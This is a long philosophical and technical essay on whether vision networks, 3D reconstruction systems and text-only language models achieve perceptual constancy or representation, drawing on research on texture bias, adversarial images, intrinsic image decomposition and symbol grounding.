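ImageNet is a collection of 1.2 million labeled photographs in 1,000 categories, and researchers have trained many convolutional networks on it. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether such networks classify images by shape or texture. They used a program that repaints one picture in the style of another to make 1,280 images, each combining the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People and four networks then sorted the images into 16 categories. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 percent of the time. ResNet-50, a standard network, chose the shape 22.1 percent of the time, and the other three networks ranged from 17.2 to 42.9 percent.

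The networks' reliance on texture seems to have come largely from their training pictures. When Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings and trained a new ResNet-50 on the result, it classified by shape 81 percent of the time. They also found that tiny patches are often enough to classify ordinary photographs. A network that could use only patches nine pixels wide included the right category among its five best guesses for 70 percent of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but this fell to 10 percent when they trained and tested the same design on repainted ones.

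Texture and outline are both properties of the object and features of the image. An elephant has wrinkled skin as well as a shape, and a picture of a cat contains an outline as well as the pattern inside it. The networks' texture bias therefore doesn't show that they tracked the image while people tracked the object, and a network that switches from texture to outline hasn't thereby moved from the proximal to the distal. A test for constancy of texture would have to show the same skin from near and far, so that its wrinkles cover different numbers of pixels, and compare it with a coarser skin whose wrinkles are the same size in the image. A cat with an elephant's skin also has no correct label, as Geirhos and colleagues told their participants.

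Later work disputes even the preference for texture. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) points out that the texture in these images also filled the background. The researchers whited out the background, and as they gradually restored it, ResNet-50's preference for texture rose. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) adds that the supposed textures contained color and pieces of outline, and that people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them toward shape.

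Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut images into a three-by-three or six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, smoothed away fine texture while mostly keeping the edges, or removed the color. Twenty people saw each image for a fifth of a second. The table gives each accuracy score as a percentage of the corresponding score on the unaltered images.

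| | Coarse shuffle | Fine shuffle | Smoothed texture | No color |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The vision transformer is a newer design that relates distant parts of an image directly, and CLIP is a transformer that learned to match pictures with text. CLIP came closest to people, and since it has as many adjustable weights as the plain transformer, the difference between them isn't due to size. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older networks depended mainly on local shape, which the fine shuffle destroys, and that better training greatly reduces this dependence. But some small, efficient networks still kept less than a quarter of their accuracy after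 the fine shuffle.

Texture may seem less important than shape partly because Burgert and colleagues removed less of it. By their own measures, the fine shuffle left about 18 percent of the shape information in a sample of images, while a nearly identical version of the smoothing filter left about 52 percent of the texture. Comparing people with networks on the same alteration is safer. Smoothing reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by about 20 percent and people's by about 2 percent, so the older claim still has some support. They also warn that shuffling creates artificial edges, and that some modern training methods alter pictures in similar ways, which may have prepared those networks for the test.

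### Familiar objects in strange poses

Viewpoint bears more directly on constancy, because turning an object can greatly change its image without changing its shape. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered 30 objects found in traffic, such as a school bus and a fire truck, and showed them to Inception-v3, a network trained on ImageNet. It labeled 83 percent of ordinary upright views correctly. At random positions and rotations, it labeled the median object correctly only 3.09 percent of the time. Turning an object by as little as 8 to 10 degrees could make the network mislabel an object it had labeled correctly.

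Distance explains part of that collapse. The random positions put some objects very far from the camera, and most of the network's correct answers were for near ones. People would presumably miss some of the tiny ones too. But rotation clearly mattered, perhaps because it changes the outline of most objects. The network did far better on ball-like objects, whose outline stays the same however they turn. Training it on the difficult poses didn't help much with new objects of the same kinds, so it seems to have learned more views of particular objects rather than how to allow for rotation.

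Even so, failing to name an upside-down bus is different from failing to perceive its shape. A person can see the shape of an unfamiliar machine without knowing what it is. A fairer test is to ask whether two pictures show the same object. Bonnen, Fu and colleagues (2024) used this kind of test in *Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models*, with over 2,000 sets of three pictures. In each set, two pictures showed one object from different angles and the third showed another object. The objects included chairs, cars and abstract shapes that nobody had seen before. More than 500 people took part.

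Since guessing among three pictures succeeds a third of the time, the researchers rescaled the scores:

score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

People averaged a score of about 78 percent, which corresponds to 85 percent accuracy on a three-way choice. The best network, the largest version of DINOv2, which learns from unlabeled photographs, scored 44 percent. A version one-thirteenth its size scored 32 percent, so the added size raised the score by only 12 points. CLIP networks averaged 29 percent, and another family did no better than guessing. *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models* found a similar weakness in 2024. Every network it tested got worse at matching points on a surface across two views as the views moved farther apart.

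People outperform networks partly because they can look for longer. Bonnen and colleagues cite experiments in which people who saw the pictures for less than a tenth of a second did about as well as networks. Given more time, people move their eyes between the relevant parts, and they took longest on the sets that networks got wrong. A network that processes each picture once, separately, has no equivalent of this longer inspection.

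### Learning from several views at once

More recent networks learn from several photographs of the same scene taken from different places. One of them, VGGT, learns to predict how far away everything in each photograph is and where the camera stood. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, gave it the three-picture task without further training. For each pair of pictures, they measured the network's confidence in its depth estimates, which is expected to be higher when both pictures show the same object. They took the picture with the lowest-confidence pairings as the odd one out. VGGT scored 83.0 percent and people 78.9 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

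The DINOv2 network that supplies VGGT's input scored only 28.5 percent. The gap between the two networks slightly exaggerates the benefit of the new training, because the same DINOv2 network scored 40 percent in 2024 with a simple classifier trained to read its output. DINOv2 also processed each picture alone, whereas VGGT could compare two pictures directly. But a gap of more than 40 points remains, and the older conclusion that people easily beat networks at this task no longer holds.

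VGGT's pattern of difficulty also resembles ours. Human accuracy rose from 63.0 percent in the group of sets where the network was least confident to 92.5 percent in the group where it was most confident. People also took longer over sets that VGGT solved only in its later layers. This correlation was 0.80 across groups of trials, but it dropped to 0.16 once the researchers controlled for confidence. They acknowledge that the same sets may be hard for people and the network even if the two solve them differently.

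Another reason for caution is that a network's confidence in a match isn't a judgment about shape. *Can These Views Be One Scene?* (2026) reports that leading 3D reconstruction networks "hallucinate" geometric support when given pictures that don't all show the same scene. These networks are trained on sets of pictures that do, and they seem to process every set as if it did too. Their confidence is therefore less reliable as a general test of whether pictures match, although VGGT's confidence was clearly informative on the three-picture task.

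### Changes too small to notice

An *adversarial example* is an input altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. For instance, a network can label an altered photograph of an elephant "clock" while people still see an elephant.

A simplified classifier shows how tiny pixel changes can reverse a network's decision. It multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and labels the image "cat" if the total is above zero and "dog" if it is below. A photograph of a dog gets a total of −0.5. An attacker then raises every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01, which is 1 percent of the range from black to white, and lowers all the others by the same amount. Each change adds only 0.0001 to the total, but together they add 1, so the total becomes 0.5 and the label changes to "cat". Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel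 out, typically shifting the total by about 0.01. A real network does much more than add, but its response to very small changes is often close to a sum like this.

This explains how tiny changes can add up, but not why a network has weights that make it vulnerable. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that the weights pick up real regularities. In Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, a *feature* is any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number. Let *y* be +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A feature is useful if the average of

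y × f(x)

is above zero, and it is *robust* if this average stays above zero after the most damaging small change to each image. A feature with an average of 0.6 that small changes can shift by 0.1 is robust. One with an average of 0.3 that they can shift by 0.5 is useful but not robust, because an attacker can bring its average down to −0.2. Ordinary training rewards both.

To test whether the fragile features are useful, Ilyas and colleagues altered ordinary training pictures slightly, so that an existing network assigned each one to a randomly chosen category, and then relabeled each picture with that category. To a person, the new pictures looked mislabeled, with dogs marked as cats and ships as frogs. Yet a network trained only on them correctly classified 63.3 percent of normal, correctly labeled test pictures in a task with ten categories, compared with 95.3 percent for training on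 the original pictures. With a selection from ImageNet, the figures were 87.9 and 96.6 percent.

In a stricter version of the experiment, every picture of one category got the same wrong label, because a little visible information might have leaked into the random labels. Anything a person could recognize now pointed to the wrong answer. The new networks still got 43.7 and 64.4 percent right, which they could hardly have done unless the invisible patterns carried over to normal pictures.

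Some adversarial examples exploit no useful features. Ilyas and colleagues mention a way to construct them, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls them "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one particular network. The main finding of Ilyas and colleagues still holds for many adversarial examples.

A pattern that predicts "cat" may come from the fine structure of fur, which is a fact about cats, or from how people photograph cats and process the pictures. The experiment can't distinguish these sources because the test pictures came from the same collections as the training pictures. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) raises the related question of whether a network's classifications of such images are bugs at all. On Burge's view, even a reliable correlation with fur would not be enough for perception.

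People are also somewhat susceptible to adversarial images. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) found that alterations that fool many different networks also influence people who have little time to look. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that subtle alterations also influence people.

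Other evidence that adversarial patterns affect human vision is weaker than it first appears. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people can often guess which label a machine will give to such an image, but they can do this without seeing the object the label names. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement between people and networks was weak and dropped almost to chance under stricter controls. Much of the agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on features such as color. At most, the fragile patterns slightly affect human vision, which wouldn't show that human vision lacks constancy.

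### When an error reveals a misjudged scene

None of these failures shows that a network tracks only the image, since people make systematic errors too. In the drawn hallway that Murray and colleagues used, for example, the back sphere looked wider than the front one because it seemed farther away. The important question is whether a system's errors follow the image itself or a misjudged scene.

We can test whether a system allows for distance when it estimates size by changing only the background. Suppose an object fills 5 degrees of the view and the background suggests that it is 10 meters away. By the visual angle formula, it should be about 0.87 meters wide. If we change the background to suggest 20 meters, a system that allows for distance should estimate about 1.75 meters, even if the object hasn't moved. A system that uses only the object's image will give the same estimate both times.

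Testing a network for perceptual constancy requires more than one background cue, because the network might just have learned to give larger answers when lines converge. If it has constancy, its errors should be about the same whether converging lines, ground texture or a second viewpoint suggests the wrong distance, including in combinations absent from training. If one misjudged distance explained the errors across all these images, that would be strong evidence of constancy. If the errors instead varied with details irrelevant to distance, and stayed the same when the suggested distance changed, that would support the charge that the network is following the image.

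Typical adversarial examples support the charge well. The alteration to the elephant photograph doesn't suggest different lighting, distance or shape, so misjudging the scene doesn't explain the answer "clock". The pose failures look similar. A network that misjudged how a bus was turned should mostly confuse it with things that could have the same outline from some angle. But in the experiment by Alcorn and colleagues, the 30 objects received 990 of the 1,000 possible labels between them. Many of those answers had low confidence, but the confident mistakes alone covered 797 labels.

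These are failures at naming things, but Burge requires only that a perceptual system have some constancies. A network's label for a bus could change with the image even if the network corrects for the lighting when it judges a color. For instance, when the color-naming network DeepCC mistook the tint of a light for the color of an object, it made the error one would expect if it had used the room's lighting to judge the color.

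Nobody seems to have settled whether the multi-view networks' errors on mismatched pictures are illusions that come from assuming a single, unchanging scene, or confident outputs produced without representing a coherent scene. A version of the table that changes shape as someone walks around it could test this. An experimenter would photograph an unfamiliar object, then replace it with one of a different shape and photograph that from another angle, choosing the two shapes so that both pictures also fit a single rigid object. If the network reports that rigid object's shape for many such pairs, its errors come from assuming a single scene.

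## Machine recovery of surfaces, light and three-dimensional shape

Most networks that researchers have compared with human vision either produce a label or choose between pictures. Other systems output distal properties directly, such as the reflectance of every visible surface or the distance to every point in a photograph. Their designers have to deal with the underdetermination problem explicitly, which makes the systems' assumptions easier to see.

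### Splitting a picture into paint and light

*Intrinsic image decomposition* separates a picture into one image of the surfaces and another of the light falling on them. Barrow and Tenenbaum posed the problem in 1978. In its simplest form, the value of each pixel is

I = A × S

where *A* is the reflectance, which engineers also call albedo, and *S* is the shading, which depends on the lighting and on how the surface is turned toward it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

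log I = log A + log S

Sums are easier to work with, but each pixel still gives one equation with two unknowns. Corbi, Serrano-Lozano and colleagues (2026), in *Albedo Estimation via Latent Bridge Matching*, note that the formula also assumes matte surfaces. Highlights and mirrors need a third term, which adds a third unknown.

Suppose five neighboring pixels have the values 128, 120, 112, 56 and 52. Their logarithms to base 2 are 7.00, 6.91, 6.81, 5.81 and 5.70, so the steps between them are −0.09, −0.10, −1.00 and −0.11. A rule that Horn developed from the retinex model attributes sharp changes to reflectance and gradual ones to the light. By this rule, the step of −1.00 means that the reflectance halves between the third pixel and the fourth, and the small steps are changes in the light. If the first surface has a reflectance of 0.8, the second has 0.4, and the light at the five pixels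 is 160, 150, 140, 140 and 130 units.

Now suppose the whole wall has a reflectance of 0.8, but a sharp-edged shadow covers the last two pixels, so that the light is 160, 150, 140, 70 and 65. Multiplying each of these by 0.8 gives 128, 120, 112, 56 and 52 again, so the rule will wrongly classify the shadow as dark paint. No rule could distinguish the two walls using these five numbers alone, so a better method has to use the rest of the picture.

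### The least effort that explains a picture

In *Shape, Illumination, and Reflectance from Shading*, Barron and Malik (2015) estimated shape and light along with reflectance, rather than treating shading as just another image, because shading comes from a shape and a light. They borrowed a comparison from Adelson and Pentland, in which a workshop has to reproduce a picture using a painter, someone who bends surfaces and someone who arranges lamps. Any of the three could produce the picture alone with enough work, but a sensible manager looks for the combination that takes the least effort overall.

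In mathematical terms, the method looks for the reflectance *R*, depth map *Z* and lighting *L* that maximize

P(R) × P(Z) × P(L), subject to I = R + S(Z, L)

Here *I*, *R* and *S* are logarithms, and *S*(*Z*, *L*) is the shading that shape *Z* would have in light *L*. The three probabilities are priors. The reflectance prior favors flat patches of paint, a small range of colors, and common colors such as gray and green over neon pink. The other two favor smooth shapes and natural lighting.

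The method did well on ten test objects whose reflectance was known. For color pictures in natural lighting, its reflectance error was less than a third of the best earlier method's. It did less well on shape. For gray pictures, its estimates of the direction each surface faced were off by about 31 degrees on average, compared with 41 degrees for simply assuming the object was flat, but its depth error was larger than under that assumption. Barron and Malik attribute this to an ambiguity in shading that affects people too. The method also cannot account for the shadow on the wall, because it computes shading only from the light and the direction each surface faces. The pictures in natural lighting were re-rendered and contained no cast shadows.

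### Agreeing with people about reflectance

Measuring the true reflectance of everything in an ordinary room is impractical. In 2014 Bell and colleagues published a benchmark, Intrinsic Images in the Wild, that uses human judgments instead. It has 5,230 photographs, mostly of indoor scenes, and nearly a million judgments about whether one of two marked points has a darker surface or both are the same. The score is the *weighted human disagreement rate*:

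WHDR = (weight of the judgments the system contradicts) / (weight of all the judgments)

More reliable judgments get more weight. If three judgments have weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and a system contradicts only the second, its score is 0.6/2.0, or 30 percent. The system's two values count as the same if they differ by less than a threshold, usually 10 percent. A system that mistakes a shadow for dark paint is penalized whenever people say that the surfaces on either side of the shadow's edge match.

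The WHDR therefore measures agreement with people, whose own lightness constancy is incomplete. A system that reproduced human illusions could score better than one that recovered the true reflectances. Corbi and colleagues add that the measure does not detect a false tint that covers both points. *Measured Albedo in the Wild* (2023) proposes separate measures for errors in intensity, color and texture.

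Many recent methods adapt *diffusion models*, image generators that start with random noise and remove it step by step. In the comparison by Corbi and colleagues, three earlier learned methods contradicted 25 to 35 percent of the weighted judgments, while Marigold, which was adapted from such a generator, contradicted 16.7 percent. The lowest figure, 12.9 percent, came from PRISM-X, which had extra training on feedback from multimodal language models. *Texture-aware Intrinsic Image Decomposition with Model- and Learning-based Priors* (2025) gives a lower figure, 10.8 percent, for CRefNet, a fine-tuned network that doesn't use diffusion, although the two papers' thresholds may differ.

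Corbi and colleagues' own method starts from the photograph instead of noise. Its results contradicted 24.4 percent of the judgments without help and 18.4 percent when a second network supplied an estimate of the shading. Adding surface directions made the results worse. People can have good color constancy while judging the light poorly, but this network benefited from an explicit estimate of how light fell on the scene. Corbi and colleagues nevertheless think progress in the field has stalled, probably because the training data are mostly computer-rendered rooms.

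These systems can also give the same surface different reflectances from different viewpoints, which is a more serious problem for constancy. According to *DANTE-W* (2026), the outputs of leading diffusion methods contain hallucinations that are inconsistent in three dimensions. *MVID* (2025) reports that when a network processes several views together, reflectance varies less between views and fewer shadows leak into it. A low WHDR on single photographs doesn't show whether a system's reflectances vary between views.

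### Graphics in reverse

A graphics program turns a description of a scene into a picture. In *inverse graphics*, an *encoder* infers the description from the picture, and a renderer turns the description back into a picture to compare with the original. Older versions guess a scene, render it, compare, adjust the guess and repeat.

Kulkarni, Whitney and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Convolutional Inverse Graphics Network*, trained two neural networks together, an encoder that reduced a picture of a face to 200 numbers and a renderer that rebuilt the picture from them. To make different numbers represent different properties, the researchers used batches of pictures in which only one property changed, such as the direction of the head. Suppose a batch shows one face turned to the left, center and right, and the number meant for identity comes out as 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. The procedure replaces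 all three values with their average, 0.4, before rendering. Only the number for head direction can now account for the differences between the pictures, so the network has to encode the direction in that number. A weaker training signal also pushes the identity values toward each other.

The result resembles objectification, since some numbers stay roughly the same as the head turns while another changes with it. But the researchers chose which variables to separate and sorted the pictures accordingly. The network's number for head direction also jumped as faces passed from one profile to the other, although a real head turns smoothly.

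Yildirim, Belledonne and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient inverse graphics in biological face processing*, trained a network to recover the shape, skin texture, lighting and pose of each face from pictures they made with a conventional graphics program. The trained network needed only a single pass and no renderer, and it explained the pictures at least as well as a guess-and-check method that took hundreds of rounds.

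They compared the network with recordings from three areas of the macaque brain that respond to faces. The monkeys had seen 25 people in seven poses each. Cells in the first area responded mainly to pose, cells in the second responded similarly to mirror-image poses, and cells in the third responded to the person in almost any pose. The network's layers went through the same stages, and its pattern correlated with the brain's at 0.96, compared with 0.36 for a network trained to recognize people. Each correlation compares only nine summary numbers, so these figures are less decisive than they sound. But the recognition network also lacked the middle stage.

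The network also predicted people's answers about whether two pictures showed the same face. The recognition network did about as well with ordinary faces, but worse when one picture showed a gray sculpture or a distorted, flattened face.

Yildirim and colleagues report that their network reproduces the hollow-mask illusion, which is better evidence that it separates shape from light. A hollow mask looks like a face that sticks out, and if the lamp is above it, the face seems to be lit from below. The two mistakes go together because a face that sticks out would have that pattern of shading only if the light came from below. One would expect this kind of error from a system that misjudges a scene, unlike the error of calling an elephant a clock.

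In the five-pixel example, dark paint in even light and pale paint in shadow reproduce the same picture exactly, so even a perfect match in the renderer's check can't show which description is right. The check only rules out descriptions that don't fit the picture, and the system has to use its priors or training to choose among the rest.

### Cameras and depth from photographs

VGGT, the network that matched people at picking out the odd object from three pictures, estimates depth and camera positions. It also produces a *point map* for each photograph, which gives the location of each visible point in the coordinates of the first camera (*VGGT*, 2025).

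The pinhole equations show why the shared coordinates matter. Rearranging x = fX/Z gives X = xZ/f. With f set to 1, a point at x = 0.5 and a depth of 4 meters lies 2 meters to the right of the camera. If the camera moves 2 meters to the right without turning, the same point appears at x = 0, straight ahead. Adding the camera's 2-meter displacement recovers the point's original coordinate. To locate the point consistently, the system has to separate changes caused by the camera's movement from properties of the scene, much as Burge says perceptual systems do.

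Photographs alone don't determine a scene's scale, since a dollhouse and a real house can produce the same set of pictures. *VG3R* (2026), for example, recovers depth only up to an overall scale. Other networks estimate the scale in meters, but only by relying on what scenes are usually like.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VGGT-Ω*, trained a successor to VGGT on about 15 times as many labeled scenes. On Sintel, a test made from an animated film, 93.5 percent of its depth estimates were within a factor of 1.25 of the truth, compared with 74.1 percent for an earlier method. Accuracy kept improving as they enlarged the network and its training data. The training videos included moving people and traffic, so the network could not rely on scenes staying still. Many of the training labels came from other reconstruction programs, including VGGT, rather than from measurements of real places.

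*Unravel* (2026) points out that these networks recover the geometry at each pixel without dividing the scene into objects or filling in hidden parts. A depth map records a surface 4 meters away in a certain direction, but it doesn't single out a particular cup, as a perception would on Burge's view.

### Depth inside an image generator

Some networks carry information about scenes that they were not trained to output. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, examined Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained without depth data. They trained a simple decoder, called a *linear probe*, to read depth from the generator's internal activity on 246 pictures, and tested it on 371 others. The error was 0.47, while the lowest error for a copy of the generator with random weights was 0.95. The probe could read the layout by the fifth of 15 steps, when the picture still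 looked like noise to a person. The depths used as correct answers were another network's estimates, so the probe's success shows agreement with that network.

Chen and colleagues then changed the generator's activity so that the probe would decode a different layout, while keeping the prompt and starting noise the same. The depth of the new pictures came closer to the altered layout, with an error of 0.63 against 1.02 for a baseline, so the generator uses the layout information.

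The evidence is less direct for surface direction and reflectance. *Boosting 3D Object Generation through PBR Materials* (2024) starts from Stable Diffusion and trains a system to predict both from a single picture. This suggests that the generator had already learned something relevant, but further training can also add new abilities. Smaller adjustments therefore give better evidence of what a generator had already learned. *VG3R* gets depth and camera parameters from a lightly adapted video generator, but Corbi and colleagues could not get satisfactory reflectance estimates from a lightly adapted image generator.

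The depth information inside Stable Diffusion works more like a plan than a perception. When the model makes a picture of a hotel room, no such room exists, and the internal layout comes before the picture. If the finished picture doesn't match the layout, the generator has failed to carry out the plan, but it hasn't misperceived a room. A generator adapted to process videos of real places is closer to perception, because the scene causes its input.

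### Accurate for whom?

A reflectance map that gives a wall the value 0.8 is wrong if the wall's reflectance is 0.4, and anyone with the right instrument can check this. But, as with a thermometer, the standard of accuracy may come only from the people who use it. Producing an explicit map of distal properties is therefore not enough to show that a system has states that are accurate or inaccurate in their own right.

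Suppose a program displays a depth map that places a cup 50 centimeters away when it is really 60. A designer who relies on the map will make a mistake, but the program does nothing further with the number, and nothing in it would change if the designer treated the map as an abstract picture. A robot using the same map would reach 50 centimeters and close its gripper short of the cup, so the error affects what the robot does even if nobody is looking at the map.

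On Millikan's theory this difference matters, because the arm is a consumer that succeeds only when the map matches the cup's position. It also helps with the distality problem, since the arm's success depends on where the cup is and not on a certain pattern of pixels. The robot's goals come from its engineers, which could be grounds for calling its intentionality derivative, but those goals don't by themselves determine which way a given depth estimate is wrong.

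Burge would not accept that missing the cup is enough to show that the robot's state has accuracy conditions, because a practical failure isn't the same as an inaccuracy. The robot could estimate the distance correctly and drop a slippery cup, or estimate it wrongly and succeed because its arm overshoots by 10 centimeters. The case would be stronger if one estimate guided several activities. If the robot reaches short, knocks the cup when trying to pass behind it and takes the cup to be smaller than it is, a single mistaken distance explains all three errors. Egan could still describe that state as one that a cup at 50 centimeters normally causes. But she could say the same of a locust that jumps short, so anyone who credits the locust with perception needs some other reason to deny it to the robot.

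Engineers already use these networks in robots. *LG-VLN* (2026) notes that they reduce the need for active depth sensors, and *Robotic Manipulation is Vision-to-Geometry Mapping* (2026) uses VGGT as the basis of a system for handling objects. Wang and colleagues also found that internal features of their network improve models that control robots. But a robot may not use the depth maps that people can read. In *VGGT-DP* (2025), the control system takes VGGT's internal features as input instead.

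The accuracy of the depth map is therefore weak evidence about what guides such a robot. Researchers could test this better with Chen and colleagues' method, by altering the internal features so that the decoded distance to the cup changes from 50 to 60 centimeters and checking whether the arm reaches 10 centimeters farther. They could repeat the test from several camera positions and in different lighting. If the arm doesn't reach farther, the distance in the map is useful to the engineers, but the robot is finding the cup some other way.

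## Language models and other systems without perception

A language model trained only on text can answer questions about cups, even though it has never received any input from one, such as the light that reaches a robot's camera. The claim that representation begins with perception may imply that such a model cannot represent anything, depending on what "begins with" means.

### Three ways of depending on perception

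The claim that perceptual constancy is the threshold of representation could mean that perception was the first form of representation to evolve. Burge thinks it was, but this has no consequences for machines, just as airplanes can fly without flapping their wings even though the first flying animals flapped theirs.

It could also mean that perception is the most basic kind of *empirical* representation, the kind that concerns things we learn about through experience. Burge holds this too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says he takes concepts such as water, sofa and arthritis to be "parasitic" upon basic perceptual categories, in complex ways that nobody fully understands. Burge also describes perception as a source of more sophisticated kinds of objectivity than it achieves itself.

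Burge doesn't seem to make the much stronger claim that every representation depends on perception. In his interview with Muñoz-Suárez, he says that different relations make different mental states what they are. For perceptions and perceptual beliefs, these are causal relations to the physical environment. For some concepts, especially those we express in language, they are relations to other people. For beliefs in logic and mathematics, the dominant relations are those of "veridicality or successful representation of a subject matter".

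Burge's remarks leave open whether a mind could do arithmetic without ever having perceived anything. He is explaining what makes a belief about numbers the belief it is, not what a thinker needs in order to have beliefs at all, and every mathematician so far has also been able to see, hear or feel.

Burge's remarks about communication matter more for language models. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks people can represent water because they have come into contact with it, learned the concept from others or theorized about it. Someone who had never come across water could therefore still think about it. But Burge describes these other people as those "whom we rely on for connection to the environment", so an empirical concept still depends on somebody's perception, though not always the thinker's own.

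Burge also defends an *Acceptance Principle*, which gives people a default right to believe what others tell them. He argues that speech and writing indicate thought, that thought indicates a rational source, and that we can rely on rational sources to present the truth. His 1998 paper on computer proof and other minds extended this work to mathematical proofs that depend on computers. The principle doesn't establish that there is thought behind a language model's sentences, because it concerns what a reader may believe, and the step from words to thought is disputed for language models. We can also trust a pocket calculator because engineers designed it well, even if nothing inside it represents a number.

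Burge once believed that people could learn something from others with a warrant that didn't depend on perception. He later called this a large mistake, because a listener or reader first has to perceive the words. A text model doesn't see or hear its input, so on his account it lacks even this first step.

### Words that lead only to other words

A language model divides text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers called a vector. In training, the model receives only text. It repeatedly predicts the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the right token more probable.

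The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this difficulty the *symbol grounding problem* in 1990. He compared it to trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. The learner could look up one string of characters and find others, but would never get from the characters to the things they stand for. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave a similar thought experiment in 2020, about a very intelligent octopus that taps the telegraph cable between two castaways. It learns the statistical patterns in their messages, cuts the cable and starts replying. It has never seen a coconut, so its messages about coconuts seem to mean something only to the castaways.

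Bender and Koller thought the octopus would reveal its lack of understanding when asked how to build a coconut catapult. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out that language models now answer such questions plausibly. But good answers don't settle whether the octopus's signals mean anything to the octopus, which is what the story is about.

The sentences that readers see from a language model surely get their meaning from the people who wrote the training text, just as the sentences in a printed encyclopedia get theirs from its writers. It is harder to tell whether training can also give a model representations that don't depend on a reader's interpretation.

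### Learning about uranium secondhand

Coelho Mollo and Millière think a language model can represent the world without perception. They set aside *sensorimotor grounding*, which links a word to something like a stored image, because it doesn't explain what makes the image about anything. They focus on *referential grounding*, which connects a representation to the thing in the world it represents. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees that this is the relevant kind but maintains that the problem remains unsolved.

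The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), takes two conditions from teleosemantics. A state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people have never been near enriched uranium, but their thoughts are still about uranium because they learned about it from others. A model could meet the first condition in the same way, by getting information about the world from what people have written.

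The comparison between a language model and a person who has only heard about uranium is limited. A photocopier also reproduces sentences about uranium, so passing them on is not enough to represent it. The person has already perceived metals, rocks and colors, and adds the new concept to others acquired more directly. A text model has no such concepts and depends entirely on other people. In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that this dependence is a substantial difference from the biological case.

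For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a later stage of training. People rank several of the model's answers to the same question by standards that usually include truthfulness. A second program learns to predict these rankings, and training then adjusts the language model's weights to raise its predicted scores. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a state that survives because it helps produce true answers has a function that involves the world, so the model misrepresents the world when it gives a false answer.

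But the people who rank the answers can reward only what they believe to be true. Suppose they are right about 950 of 1,000 questions. They will approve 950 answers from a model that follows the facts and all 1,000 from a model that follows their beliefs, so training favors the second model. This is the distality problem again, with the raters' opinions as the nearer link in the causal chain. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that raters are told to reward true answers, and that a state can have a function it often fails to perform. But training adjusts the weights to fit the rankings, not the instructions. Their case would be stronger for training that checks answers against something other than opinion, such as whether a computer program runs.

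A reader of the blog post raised a different objection, that engineers also tune the internal states of a simple industrial controller until it behaves successfully, so the controller seems to meet the second condition too. Burge makes the same complaint about teleosemantics in general, and he would reject the argument for language models even if training rewarded only truth.

### Thinkers that have never sensed anything

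One can also deny that thought needs grounding in the senses. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding*, a lecture he gave in January 2023, defends this view by imagining a *pure thinker*, a being that thinks but has never been able to sense anything or form mental images. The idea has a long history. In the eleventh century Avicenna described a man who comes into existence floating in the air, unable to see and with his limbs held apart, and who still knows that he exists. (As Chalmers notes, the floating man has senses and merely isn't using them.)

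Chalmers's pure thinker might begin by judging that one plus one is two and go on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. This seems conceivable, and Chalmers thinks that what seems conceivable is possible unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. He considers several possible reasons, including Burge's anti-individualism. He accepts that a person's concept of two can depend on the environment, for instance when they defer to other speakers. But this doesn't show that everyone's concept of two must do so.

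A pure thinker could form abstract hypotheses about the causes of its thoughts, but it would arguably lack the concepts of water and Barack Obama, because it has no connection to either. Chalmers therefore adds language. A *thinker/talker* that receives enough sentences about Obama could think about him, because other speakers' use of the name connects it to him. It still could not fully master the concept of red, or perhaps the concept of space. It could use the word "red" correctly, like a person who knows everything about color but has only ever seen black and white.

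Chalmers and Burge disagree less than one might expect. Both allow communication to connect a thinker to things it has never perceived, and neither thinks mathematical content depends on perceived objects. Chalmers argues only that having no senses would not prevent language models from thinking, without claiming that they do think. That answers the simplest argument that language models can't think, but Burge would still ask what makes a system a thinker, and we can't settle that question for an actual machine by appealing to what is conceivable.

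### What is proximal for a text model?

The proximal stimulation of a text model, if it has any, is the sequence of tokens. The distal property is harder to identify. For a sentence about a red barn, it could be a property of the sentence's meaning, of the writer's beliefs or of the barn.

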